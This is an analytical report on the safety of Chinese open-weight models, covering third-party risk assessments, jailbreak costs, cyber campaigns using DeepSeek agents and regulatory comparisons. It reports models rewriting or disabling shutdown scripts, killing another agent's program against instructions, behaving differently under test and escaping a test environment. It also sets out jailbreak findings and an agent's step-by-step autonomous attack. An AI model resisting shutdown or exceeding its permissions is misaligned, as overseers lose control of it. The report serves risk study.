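The most useful recent evidence on a Chinese model comes from Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek paid for. It compares the August 2026 version of V4 Pro with the April version, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The August version scored above baselines set by human experts or other people on some biology benchmarks. Concordia AI thinks the model may make it easier to troubleshoot laboratory work and interpret DNA and protein sequences. These skills are useful in ordinary medical research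 but could also help someone trying to produce a pathogen. The model's chemistry knowledge was extensive, but it did not match the strongest models on difficult reasoning or knowledge of hazardous compounds.

V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best closed models and the best open-weight models in every area tested. This is reassuring about DeepSeek but less so about open models in general, because at least one other open-weight model is more capable in each area. Benchmarks also aren't enough to determine how much a model would help in practice, since a person who gets a correct answer about a failed experiment still needs the materials, equipment and patience to run it again.

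DeepSeek had no part in designing the tests or interpreting the results, and it agreed the fee in advance. But Concordia AI also wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, so it has worked with two of the companies whose models it compared. The assessment is still a clear improvement on DeepSeek's earlier practice. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the documentation for some of the company's previous models. However, people had already been using V4 Pro for about three months when the new assessment appeared.

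### Models that interfere with their own shutdown

Testers also look for signs that a model might escape its operator's control. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro had only a limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long. Without extra guardrails, however, it often rewrote scripts meant to shut it down.

Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, saw something similar in a smaller DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. This fell to 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In another test, it stopped a different AI agent's program to free up memory, though its instructions forbade it to interfere. Fangcun received no money from DeepSeek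 and tested the model through the public API.

The drop from 39% to 2% suggests that a careful operator can prevent most of this with one clear instruction. But many operators will not think to include it, and V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter in the week after its release. Both groups also noticed that the DeepSeek models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested, so they could behave better or worse in ordinary use.

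### How well the refusals hold

Safeguards on Chinese open models have done little to hinder AISI's tests. V4 Pro refused a few of the short hacking tasks in the July study, mostly in reverse engineering, but it refused inconsistently and soon attempted them anyway. Kimi K3's safeguards did not interfere with testing, and K3.1 Pro refused nothing on the ranges.

The safety organisation FAR.AI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro refuses almost all direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but that these refusals do not hold when someone deliberately tries to bypass them (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, 2026).

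The results from FAR.AI and AISI are compatible, because the two organisations asked the model for different things. An explicit request for help with a crime is easy to recognise, but an instruction to get into a network and report what is there looks the same whether it comes from a thief or a security consultant hired by the network's owner. A developer that trained its model to refuse all such work would lose the consultants as customers.

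In Concordia AI's tests, V4 Pro's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the kind of risk, when testers attacked its safeguards and adapted their methods as they went. Extra guardrails around the model improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points and helped most with biology. With these guardrails on, V4 Pro was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models.

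People who download the weights can run the model without these guardrails. Concordia AI tested through an API and did not retrain the model, so the model could still refuse requests even in the tests without guardrails. Concordia AI concludes that lower dangerous abilities "do not necessarily mean lower deployment risk", which is true, though a weak model without safeguards is still much less worrying than a strong one.

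The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes another evaluation with similar results, which found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the best American models in ability but far behind them in safety. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported that safeguards against misuse were improving across the models it monitors, but safety against loss of control was not. In August, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the monitoring covers both American and Chinese developers, so neither trend reflects Chinese models alone.

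The political training that Chinese rules encourage remains in the published models, but it mainly affects answers in Chinese, so foreign users see relatively little of the censorship. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English.

### Do closed models' safeguards fail too?

Evidence suggests that people regularly get round the safeguards on some closed models, which supports the argument, common among defenders of open models, that publishing the weights changes little. The evidence does not support that argument for the best closed models.

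In July 2026 FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to find a reliable way past the safeguards of four leading closed models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the costs differed more than a hundredfold. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak (one method that works on many different requests) for less than an estimated $14,000. The safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro failed.

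A price of $14,000 would deter most people, but it would not deter a government, and a wealthy criminal group could pay it. Anthropic or OpenAI could also notice the method, block it for everyone and close the attacker's account, so the attacker might have to pay again. With an open model, one person can remove the refusals and share the result with everyone.

Some earlier tests also found large differences between models. The China Media Project, a research group, got past the safeguards on DeepSeek's own website in five minutes. It contrasted this with AISI's tests of several unnamed models, some of which took up to seven hours to get past. Different people ran these tests with different methods, so the exact ratio between the times means little. The DeepSeek test does show that a Chinese company can have weak safeguards even on a service it fully controls.

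A developer's nationality does not explain the pattern very well. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded AI companies on their safety practices and gave failing marks to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. Anthropic came first, and Mistral came last even though the European Union has some of the world's strictest AI rules. The index judges companies rather than individual models, but like FAR.AI's tests, it shows very large differences among American developers.

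An attacker needs only one suitable model and will presumably choose the one easiest to misuse. If Grok 4.5 can do the job, a Chinese open model adds little to what the attacker could already do. The open model adds more when the job needs many hours of uninterrupted work, as an attack on a whole network does, because xAI and Google can still cut off a customer halfway through.

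## Have Chinese open models been used to do harm?

Attackers have used Chinese AI models to break into computers, but there is no good public evidence that they needed the published weights to do it. Investigators found that DeepSeek's models were used in three hacking campaigns in 2026. They could tell how the attacker reached the model in only one campaign, and it was through DeepSeek's own online service. AI-assisted attacks rose markedly in the autumn, and British officials attributed this partly to cheap open models but did not say who had made them. Attackers have also misused closed American models.

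### A hacker in Zhuhai

Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported the best documented case. A Chinese-speaking hacker in the southern city of Zhuhai connected a DeepSeek model to Hermes Agent, an open-source program that lets a model run commands on a computer, and sent the agent orders over Telegram.

Unit 42 recovered the log of one session from May 2026 and found no instructions from the hacker after the initial task. The model worked through these steps:

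1. It picked a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and downloaded public attack code. It found 84 installations and one that looked vulnerable, but the target's settings blocked the attack.
2. It compared how widely ten other families of software were in use and chose n8n, an automation tool with about 647,000 installations.
3. It sampled about 100 of the 25,209 installations in China, probed roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. The attack needed a form that anyone could fill in without logging in, and none of the three had one.

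All of these autonomous attacks failed. Working manually, the hacker stole data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix networking equipment and ran commands on 11 other systems. DeepSeek may have helped indirectly, because the hacker also used it to sort through news of recent vulnerabilities, but Unit 42 did not trace any successful break-in to DeepSeek.

The hacker used DeepSeek's API, so the company could in principle have noticed the requests and closed the account. The campaign could have gone the same way even if DeepSeek had never published any weights. The hacker hid their use of two American tools behind a third-party proxy but connected to DeepSeek directly, which suggests they had little fear of DeepSeek catching them. Unit 42 thinks the hacker settled on DeepSeek because it had minimal safety controls. That is a criticism of how DeepSeek ran its service, and Chinese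 rules already require the company to monitor the service's users.

### DeepSeek with Claude Code

In June 2026 the security company Hunt.io discovered a more damaging campaign through a directory of 2,431 files that the attackers had left open to the internet. Its report, *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek to Target Government* (2026), describes how they broke into a Thai government system, where they took employees' names and national ID numbers, and an Afghan government website that collects citizens' complaints. The attackers also broke into two Taiwanese companies and scanned more than 5,890 government machines in ten countries.

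Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, ran the commands, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, did the reasoning. The two helped with reconnaissance, attack code and fake login pages. This is the clearest case of such a model contributing to real break-ins, but Hunt.io does not say whether the attackers ran V4 Pro themselves or rented access to it.

It is also unclear whether Claude, Anthropic's American model, took part. Claude Code is a program that passes work to a model, and people can set it up to use models other than Claude. Some of the damage did not depend on AI. The attackers broke into the Thai system with SQLMap, a free tool hackers have used for many years.

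### Vapor Panda and ARTEX

The largest case involves a Chinese state-backed espionage group that the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda. In the 11 days from 17 October, the group targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, American defence companies and telecommunications providers. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) identified DeepSeek and another commercial model in the attacks.

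The group used ARTEX, attack software published as an open-source tool for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a network with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A main agent divides the job among planning and worker agents, and all of them run on a separate language model. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*, ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek in this campaign and also used a second model, which CrowdStrike could not identify.

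A human operator still chose the targets and stepped in at important moments. For example, the operator gave the agents authentication keys from 2022 that a Greek government body had probably never changed. The agents used the keys to forge an administrator's credentials and read the body's email.

The speed of the attacks was new. In Kapko (2026), *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike says that human hackers typically entered up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. In one intrusion, the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens. In July, British and American testers limited Kimi K3 to 100 million tokens per simulated attack, The Decoder reported. The two counts may not be directly comparable, but real attackers may be willing to use far more tokens than testers do.

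The number of successful attacks is less certain. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group had installed malware at nine organisations. It also told Kapko that about 70% of the targets, or some 140, had definitely or probably been compromised. Nine is the safer figure, because CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence in many of the 140 cases.

Neither Kapko nor Zorz specifies which DeepSeek model the group used. The model's weights may not have been public, because DeepSeek had offered its updated V4 Pro only through its API since August. A Chinese state group is also a poor test of rules on publishing weights, because Beijing could ban every such release and still give its own hackers access to Chinese models.

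### Attacks in which nobody has named the model

In many other cases, investigators know which attack software the hackers used but not which model was behind it. Microsoft found that Storm-0940, another group aligned with the Chinese state, used ARTEX to attack customers of the software company ConnectWise. The agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations' cloud accounts, and in several attacks they went from first contact to privileged access in under three hours, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) reports that an unidentified attacker used ARTEX to steal data from South Korean financial institutions.

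The security company Kaspersky described a campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The attackers, who were probably Chinese speakers, broke in manually and then installed an agent from another open-source framework, CyberStrikeAI. The agent took three to four days to gain control of administrator accounts. The attackers' language is weak evidence of which model they used, since Chinese-speaking attackers have also used American models.

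The cases differ in what investigators could establish:

| Campaign | Model | How the attackers reached it | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker in Zhuhai | DeepSeek | DeepSeek's own API | Autonomous attacks failed |
| Attacks on Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan | DeepSeek V4 Pro, run through Claude Code | Unknown | Several break-ins and stolen data |
| Vapor Panda | DeepSeek and an unidentified commercial model | Unknown | Malware at nine organisations, probably more break-ins |
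| Storm-0940 | Not named | Unknown | Privileged access to some cloud accounts |
| Educational institutions in Africa and Latin America | Not named | Unknown | Control of administrator accounts |

Criminals clearly do use altered open models to make abusive imagery, as Casper and colleagues found, but that finding covers open image generators in general. Stable Diffusion, the first to become widely popular, came from European researchers and the London company Stability AI, so offenders did not need a Chinese model to start.

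### The autumn rise in attacks

Attacks by AI agents increased suddenly in October. In late September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in the first 30 days of October. Part of that increase could be due to investigators getting better at recognising ARTEX, but government agencies also noticed a rise.

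On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September. It blamed the wide availability of attack frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). These resellers sell access to companies' closed models without permission, so attackers can use the models without opening an account in their own name.

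This is the strongest official statement linking open models to the rise, but the NCSC did not mention China or specify how much open models and resellers each contributed. Many of the open models are probably Chinese, because Chinese companies make most of the strongest and cheapest ones, but this is an inference from the market, not an NCSC finding.

American agencies have said even less about models. On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement. (The FBI uses "super intelligence" to mean "artificial intelligence", following an order from the Trump administration.) The notice names ARTEX but no AI model. According to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026), the FBI did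 not identify the attackers or announce any arrests. The US cybersecurity agency CISA said that week that it had responded to "numerous" incidents, but it did not give a number or separate attempts from successful break-ins.

The timing does not show whether the models or the attack software made the difference. ARTEX came out in July 2026, the same month as Kimi K3's weights, and attackers adopted it within weeks. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 at the end of August. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in the software around a model, which turns a chatbot into an agent that can act by itself.

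ARTEX is itself Chinese-made, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*. It spread much as an open-weight model would. It disappeared from GitHub, the main site for sharing code, on 8 October after reports of abuse. The Hacker News cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the takedown. Some of these panels belong to researchers and security teams rather than attackers.

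### Misuse of closed American models

In November 2025, before any of these campaigns came to light, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002, had used Claude Code to automate large-scale intrusions. Apostol's *The Rise of Autonomous Cyber Operations* recounts that a Claude-based agent carried out the vast majority of the attack by itself, using open-source tools and known vulnerabilities. Vapor Panda used much the same method with DeepSeek eleven months later, but a capable state group evidently did not need an open model for it.

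The Zhuhai hacker tried American models too. Unit 42 found only connection tests in the Claude Code records. But the hacker had also given OpenAI's Codex full access to the folders that held the attack code, and Unit 42 noticed that these folders matched the successful campaigns. The chat logs were missing, so Unit 42 could not confirm that Codex had helped. Codex may have contributed more to the actual thefts than DeepSeek did.

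OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules. After repeated attempts, OpenAI's systems flagged and disabled an account, before Unit 42 had shared its findings. OpenAI believes the account belonged to the campaign. The closed model was therefore at least a partial obstacle to the hacker, while DeepSeek apparently was not.

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) documents attackers' use of its closed Gemini models and other companies' tools. Arghire (2026) reports in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* that state-backed groups and criminals are both adopting frameworks in which several agents work together.

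### Why a privately run model is hard to detect

The victim of an attack can see network traffic, login attempts and any malware left behind, but these don't normally show which model generated the commands. In the Kaspersky case, the program on the victims' machines contained no AI and only ran commands from a model on the attackers' server.

The same limit applies to the signs the FBI tells defenders to look for: very fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests, and the word "artex" in file names or in the labels that programs send to websites. These signs can point to an AI agent or to particular attack software, but an agent running on Kimi could leave the same signs as one running on Claude.

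Investigators usually learn which model an attacker used because the company hosting it notices the misuse, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, or because the attacker makes a mistake. Unit 42 could read the Zhuhai hacker's files because the AI agent, when told to start a file server, shared the hacker's whole home directory with the internet. Andy Piazza of Unit 42 told IT Brew that this let the team read the instructions the hacker was giving the models. Hunt.io also depended on an open directory, and CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the agents' work.

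When attackers run a downloaded model on their own hardware, no host can notice the misuse, so it can be confirmed only in the second way. Confirmed cases would probably be few whether this kind of misuse is common or rare. As an illustration, if investigators had a 1% chance of identifying the model in each attack, there would be about a 37% chance that they had confirmed no cases after 100 attacks (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37).

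The known cases also overrepresent careless attackers and those who used closed models, because the companies behind closed models can look for misuse and publish what they find. The larger number of reports about closed models therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they are misused more often.

None of this is evidence that secret misuse is widespread. Attackers have good reasons to rent a model, since running the largest ones takes very expensive hardware and DeepSeek's service is cheap. The Zhuhai hacker did not run a private copy, and others may not either, as long as hosted services don't stop them.

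### Defenders' use of open models

Hugging Face's investigators used a Chinese open-weight model after the July 2026 break-in because American commercial models had refused part of the work. The Decoder reported that open-weight models also helped the company fend off the attack.

The episode shows a drawback of strict refusals. A security team responding to an incident cannot wait days for a company to approve an exception, but it can start at once if it already has a model on its own machines.

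Developers of closed models could reduce this problem by approving defenders in advance. Foerster told Hall that some companies offer special access to researchers who work on defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Open models are the obvious alternative for those academics.

Attackers gain more from AI than defenders do, at least for now. Dave Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely because automated defences are not mature enough to rely on. An attacker can usually try another target if an agent makes a mistake, but a hospital may lose a system it needs.

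### How much harm the models have added

So far, the added harm is mainly more attacks. The NCSC found no new weaknesses among those that attackers were exploiting, and said good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. CISA likewise described familiar tactics used against familiar flaws, but faster and against more organisations at once. This can still do a lot of damage, because many organisations were safe only while attackers lacked the time to target them.

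Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) points out that attack frameworks also reduce the skill an attacker needs. Cheap models with weak safeguards therefore probably help less skilled criminals the most. They help state groups less, because those groups have other options. The Zhuhai case fits this only in part, because DeepSeek did not refuse to attack but did not succeed.

The available evidence doesn't show how much of this added harm comes from publishing weights. A cheap hosted service with little monitoring could have supported the Zhuhai attacks just as well, and resellers of closed models may account for some of the autumn rise. The best evidence that publishing weights contributed would be an attack that investigators traced to a private copy of a model, especially one with its refusals removed. Unit 42, Hunt.io and CrowdStrike reported no such attack.

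The autumn figures are also weak evidence about the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot published its weights only in November, after the rise had begun, so attackers had hardly any time to build tools around private copies.

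## Would American or British rules have stopped the same release?

American or British rules would probably not have stopped the release. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 from Beijing on 27 July 2026, and it could lawfully have done the same from San Francisco or London. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom licenses AI models, and K3's training probably used too little computing power for California's safety law to apply. But the American government can put heavy pressure on domestic companies, and it might have done so if the model had been stronger.

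K3 is a good test case because its release caused so much concern abroad. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington on the day of the launch. If American and British rules would also have allowed the release, the difference between those rules and China's did not cause it.

### Kimi K3 as a Californian model

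If Moonshot had been a Californian company that offered K3 as a service on 16 July and uploaded the weights eleven days later, the federal review of new models would not have stopped the release. The review was not ready until August, and it excluded open-weight models.

The government could also have tried export controls. GDN Online pointed out that the government had used them against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, a month before K3's launch. For eleven days K3 ran only on Moonshot's own service, so a similar order could have taken it offline. It is much less clear that the Commerce Department could have forbidden Moonshot to publish the weights, because American export rules generally exclude published technology. A court might have had to decide whether that exclusion protects a company that is about to publish.

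Officials would also have needed a reason to act. K3 was far behind the leading American models in the government's hacking tests, and OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Blocking K3 a week later would have been odd, although an open-weight release is harder to correct.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a harder case. Moonshot published its weights in November, and in British tests it attacked simulated networks about as well as Mythos 5, one of the two models that the American government had forced offline. If a Californian company had announced plans to publish such a model, American officials might well have tried to stop it. This is a guess, because no American rule required them to act and their own framework exempted open models.

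If Moonshot had been based in California, it might also have kept K3's weights private for business reasons, even if no law required it. It could have bought more chips, and American customers would have been more willing to send it their data. But some American companies do publish large models. Thinking Machines Lab and Nvidia have both released models with more than 500 billion parameters, and neither needed a licence.

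### How much computing power K3 took to train

California's SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Moonshot has not published K3's total, but a rough estimate is possible from the usual rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Moonshot's model card for K3 lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. At about six operations per active parameter, training took about 6.24 × 10^11 operations per token. The card does not give the number of training tokens, but Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations.

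Moonshot trained K3's predecessor on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). K3 would have needed more than ten times as many.

| Tokens used to train K3 | Estimated operations | Share of California's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion, as for Kimi K2 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 10% |
| 30 trillion | 1.9 × 10^25 | 19% |
| 60 trillion | 3.7 × 10^25 | 37% |
| 160 trillion | 1.0 × 10^26 | 100% |

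The estimate could be too low for two reasons. First, the rule of thumb leaves out some of the computation a model uses to relate distant parts of a long text to one another. This probably matters less for K3 than for most models, because about three-quarters of its layers use a method that needs less computation, the amount growing in proportion to the length of the text.

The larger uncertainty is how much computing Moonshot used for training after the original run. California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, as well as the original run. Moonshot did a lot of both. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes how the company trained nine specialised versions of the model, combined them into one, and created 51.2 million small virtual computers for training and testing. But if the original run used 30 trillion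 tokens, the later training would have needed more than four times as much computing to bring the total to 10^26. That is possible but unlikely, because Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions for lack of chips.

K3 was therefore probably below the threshold, perhaps by a factor of three to ten. Epoch AI, which keeps a database of AI models, estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first to cross it, in February 2025, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Moonshot came close to the frontier with less compute partly by improving the model's design. It says K3 uses training compute about 2.5 times as effectively as K2 did. A threshold based on the number of operations doesn't reflect such improvements, so capable models will increasingly fall below it as developers become more efficient.

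### What California would have required

If the estimate is right, SB 53 would have required nothing of Moonshot for K3. If it is wrong, Moonshot would have had to publish a report on the model and, if its revenue was high enough, a safety framework.

Moonshot published some of this anyway. Its technical report includes results from the company's own hacking tests, according to ArXivIQ's summary. K3 found 16 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, but it failed to produce a working exploit in 75% of the tests in which it had to take control of an operating system's core. A company would not break SB 53 by disclosing results like these and then publishing the weights, as long as its framework permitted the release.

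According to cybersecurity researchers cited by MacCarthy, K3 also escaped from a test environment, though it did not get into anyone else's systems. A Californian developer probably wouldn't have had to report the escape as a serious incident, because it harmed nobody.

SB 1047, the stronger Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would probably not have covered K3 either, because it also used a threshold of 10^26 operations. American legislators would have needed a different test for coverage as well as stricter duties.

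### Kimi K3 as a British model

If Moonshot had been based in London, British rules would not have required it to test K3 for dangerous abilities or tell anyone before uploading it. AISI would probably have asked for early access, but the company could have refused.

Moving the company to Britain might not have changed the testing much, because AISI and CAISI tested K3 before its weights came out. The way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run, as TechInformed also reported. A British developer might have given them fuller access, and they could then have warned ministers earlier and in more detail. But ministers had no power to stop the release.

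The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was not yet law, and even on its broadest reading it would have mattered only if an essential service depended on K3.

The table shows the rules that would have applied to K3's weights in each country.

| Country | Duty before release | Test required | Power to block | Duty after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, July 2026 | None for the weights | None for the weights | No specific rule, but the government could have stopped it by other means | None for the weights |
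| China, under the October draft | Export licence, issued almost automatically | None announced | Yes, by refusing or delaying the licence | None announced |
| United States, federal | None | None | No licensing power; an export-control order against publication would be legally doubtful | None |
| United States, California | Probably none; a published report if K3 exceeded 10^26 operations | The developer's own risk assessment, if K3 exceeded the threshold and revenue exceeded $500 million | None | Probably none; reports of serious incidents if K3 exceeded the threshold |
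| United Kingdom | None | None; AISI tests by agreement | None | None specific to AI developers |

### The Chinese draft could catch what American law misses

K3 is well above the 2-trillion-parameter threshold in China's October draft. It would probably also have met the draft's ranking test, which covers models in the world's top ten. When Moonshot published the weights, K3 ranked first on a web programming leaderboard and fourth on Artificial Analysis's general index.

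The draft would therefore cover a model like K3, while California's law probably would not. Under the draft, Moonshot would have had to report the release to the Ministry of Commerce and get a licence. In California it could have uploaded the file without telling anyone. The proposed Chinese rule is stricter on this point than any American or British one.

But the draft would not affect K3, because it excludes technology that companies have already published. The stricter rule would do little to delay a new model of the same size, because future open releases would get automatic licences, as Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also reports. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes an account linked to China's state broadcaster as saying that companies "can continue with their commercialization efforts as usual".

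The size test also misses some models that matter more for misuse, and mostly catches the ones that are hardest for an ordinary criminal to run. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which attackers used in the break-ins in Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. It is below the Chinese size threshold, and DeepSeek would have had to train it on about 340 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, another strong hacking model, is smaller still. Only the ranking test could catch either model.

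The proposal most likely to have blocked K3 is Huang Li's negative list, which includes models that can help find software vulnerabilities. Moonshot's own tests showed that K3 could do this, but no government has adopted the list.

### Is permissive Chinese law the weak point?

Critics of China point to how its models behave. According to a Just Security article that favours restrictions, Chinese models complied with requests about romance-investment frauds, in which a criminal courts someone online and then sells them a fake investment, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. MacCarthy describes a test in which a Chinese open-weight model, with its guardrails removed, answered when Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus.

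No American statute requires a language model to refuse to help with romance fraud, so these examples are worrying but are not evidence about the law. Anthropic and OpenAI choose to train their models to refuse, and the safeguards of two other American companies, xAI and Google, failed in FAR.AI's tests last summer. Yoon's example would also work with an American open-weight model once someone had removed its refusals. A model's answer may also not be a usable method, and MacCarthy does not say whether an expert checked it.

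China can still be criticized for not requiring Moonshot to test K3 for dangerous abilities. Its existing rules are no weaker than other countries' on this point, but a testing requirement would do more good in China than anywhere else because so many of the strongest open-weight models come from there.

### Is Washington just as permissive?

The Jamestown Foundation argues that Washington has no legal tool for controlling published weights. It cites the Chinese legal scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, who noted in June that American law treats a model uploaded to Hugging Face as published, which lets Chinese models spread worldwide and makes them hard for American regulators to block. The August framework supports this view, since officials could have included open-weight models but left them out.

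The best reply is that the same permissive rule has different effects in China and the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models closed, so the models released openly under American law are mostly weaker ones. Several leading Chinese developers publish their best models, which gives China more reason than the United States to regulate publication.

This reply is convincing as long as American companies keep to that choice. Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, so the United States may soon face the same question about a strong American model.

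### Has Beijing judged the risk acceptable?

Webster thinks the Chinese government could have stopped K3 but decided that it did not need to, partly because it is confident in its control of the internet at home. He also says that an attacker needs skill and computing power as well as a model, so it is hard to say which new ability would make China much more vulnerable than it already is. If officials became worried about biological weapons, he adds, they could require developers to remove dangerous material from the training data without banning open releases.

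Chinese officials may also expect problems to appear in American models first. Chinese experts told Webster that if AI systems become unexpectedly dangerous, the danger will probably appear in the leading American models before it appears in Chinese ones, which would give Beijing time to block the next release. Webster estimates that the American models are about six months ahead.

If Beijing waits to see whether American models cause trouble, it may miss the risk of deliberate misuse. A closed American model might cause little harm for six months because of its developer's controls, and Beijing could wrongly conclude that an open model with the same abilities would be safe. Waiting works better for finding faults in the model itself, such as a tendency to escape from tests.

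In August Webster asked whether officials would tolerate an open model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. Moonshot's release of K3.1 Pro suggests that they would tolerate at least one that matches Mythos at attacking whole networks. But AISI had not yet published its comparison when the weights came out, and Moonshot had said that it had reduced the model's hacking ability, so officials may have allowed the release without knowing how capable the model was.

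Beijing's judgement is also less reassuring because its officials presumably weigh the risk to China, while many of the possible victims live elsewhere. Webster expects them to care about China's reputation if a Chinese model caused a catastrophe, and he compares this with the blame China faced over Covid. That gives them some reason to consider foreigners, though probably less than a foreign government would have.

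### Do hardware needs limit the danger?

The Zhipu engineer who spoke to the Jamestown Foundation thought that publishing the largest models changes little, because most people cannot run them at a threatening scale. The way K3 is stored supports this view. People often shrink a model to fit on cheaper machines by storing each parameter in fewer bits, but Moonshot already stores most of K3's parameters in about four bits each, which is why all 2.8 trillion take up only 1.56 terabytes. Shrinking the file much further would probably make the model noticeably worse.

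The best reply to the hardware argument is that an attacker can rent the model, and in AISI's tests a successful attack with K3.1 Pro cost only about $42. But the American and British governments can regulate hosting companies in their own countries. The hardware needed to run the largest models is therefore a better reason to regulate hosts than to do nothing.

### Do cheap Chinese models discourage American rules?

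American companies use Chinese competition as an argument against regulation. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter from 25 companies, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM, that urged Congress not to restrict open models prematurely. The consultancy AKE Group summarises the argument as a warning that restrictions would leave the field to Chinese laboratories, which face no equivalent limit.

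The argument seems to have had some effect. MacCarthy attributes the exemption for open models partly to Nvidia's campaign. He says the campaign began as a response to officials who had suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. If he is right, Chinese competition indirectly weakened an American safety measure. The only evidence is the order of events and one informed observer's interpretation.

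But strong Chinese models have also made some American politicians keener on restrictions. The Jamestown Foundation notes that by July, people in Washington were discussing bans based on a model's country of origin and labels showing that origin. California and New York both passed their laws after DeepSeek's R1 shocked investors. Newsom vetoed the stronger Californian bill before R1 came out, so panic over R1 cannot explain the veto.

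The companies on both sides also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and AKE Group points out that cheap models reduce the profits that Anthropic and OpenAI need for research. A second Just Security article accuses Anthropic of using national security law to remove its main open-source competitors. These motives are a reason to look for evidence beyond what the companies say about each other, though they do not make either side wrong.

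### Would stricter American rules push users towards Chinese models?

Companies are switching to Chinese models, mostly because of price. The chief technology officer of the delivery company DoorDash told Fortune (2026) that it was moving "lower-level work" to Kimi, which gave better quality at lower cost. Brookings likewise attributes the growing popularity of Chinese models, including in the United States, to near-frontier performance at a fraction of the price.

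Regulation can hardly have caused much of this. According to AKE Group, Chinese models overtook American ones in weekly token volume early in 2026, before the federal government had set up any review of new models. California's law was already in force, but publishing a safety framework costs little compared with running a frontier model. Such costs are also far too small to explain the price differences, since Claude Fable 5 costs more than three times as much per output token as K3.

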